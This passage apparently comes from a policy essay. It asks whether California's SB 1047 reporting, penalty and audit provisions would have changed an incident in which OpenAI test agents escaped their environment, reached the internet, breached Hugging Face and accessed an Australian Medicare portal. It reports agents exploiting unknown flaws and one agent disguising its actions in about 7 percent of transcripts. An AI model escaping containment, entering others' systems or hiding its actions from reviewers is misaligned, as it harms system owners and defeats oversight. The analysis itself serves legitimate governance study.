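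If the reporting deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have met it easily, since it told Hugging Face that day and the public a day later. If it ran from 5 July, the report would have been due three days before the attack. Under the 15-day deadline that Anthropic had requested, and that SB 53 later adopted for most incidents, that report would have been due a week after the attack ended.

The earlier events were less clearly reportable. Before July, the agents had misused OpenAI's own systems and some exposed Hugging Face accounts, which fell far short of a critical harm. OpenAI says that on 5 July its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board. But the responders had found what amounted to a takeover of an internal system, and a court would probably have treated their knowledge as the company's.

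Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. A short deadline might have forced someone senior to decide what the signs meant. Anthropic objected that such a deadline would distract the people trying to contain the problem.

OpenAI delayed reporting that one of its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal. The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline would have applied only to incidents that raised the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and this one, though serious for the Australian government, might not have. Even if it had, OpenAI would have owed the report to California's Attorney General. The bill did not require developers to notify the owners of systems their models had entered, such as Hugging Face or the Australian government.

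### What could California have done afterwards?

The Attorney General could have sought a penalty without showing $500 million of damage. But the Attorney General would have had to prove that OpenAI violated the bill, for example by ignoring its own protocol, and that the violation led to the copying of Hugging Face's code. If training the research model had used $1 billion of computing, the penalty could have reached $100 million. A court could also have ordered OpenAI to keep such tests offline until it had fixed the environment. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily, so an order would have mattered mainly if the company had wanted to restart early.

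A compulsory audit would have differed from the outside review that OpenAI arranged. The investigators spent six days on site. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a slightly longer official period, but almost everything they read dated from that week. Their remit excluded the warnings in May and the company's own response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledged that some of their drafting decisions reflected a concern that other developers might stop inviting outsiders in.

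SB 1047 would have given the auditor a right to the unredacted material needed to check every safety duty, and the developer could not have limited the audit to a single week. But the developer would still have chosen and paid the auditor. An annual audit might also have come too late, since only two months passed between the first attempt to misuse the software store, on 8 May, and the escape in July. The auditor also could not have taken the records at face value, because an agent successfully disguised some of what it was doing in about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

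### What the bill would have required and what it would have prevented

The text shows what OpenAI would have had to do. Whether those duties would have prevented the breach is conjecture.

The amended bill could most plausibly have made a difference by changing the decision of 27 June. OpenAI's responders had linked the suspicious network activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. A protocol that automatically required stopping after an escape attempt might have changed that decision. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

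The events of the following week are evidence against this. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software store offline. By the next day, it had also stopped giving new tests the shared login and blocked the flaws it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the public internet again. They soon exploited another previously unknown flaw. A developer could have made the same mistake while following a sensible protocol exactly.
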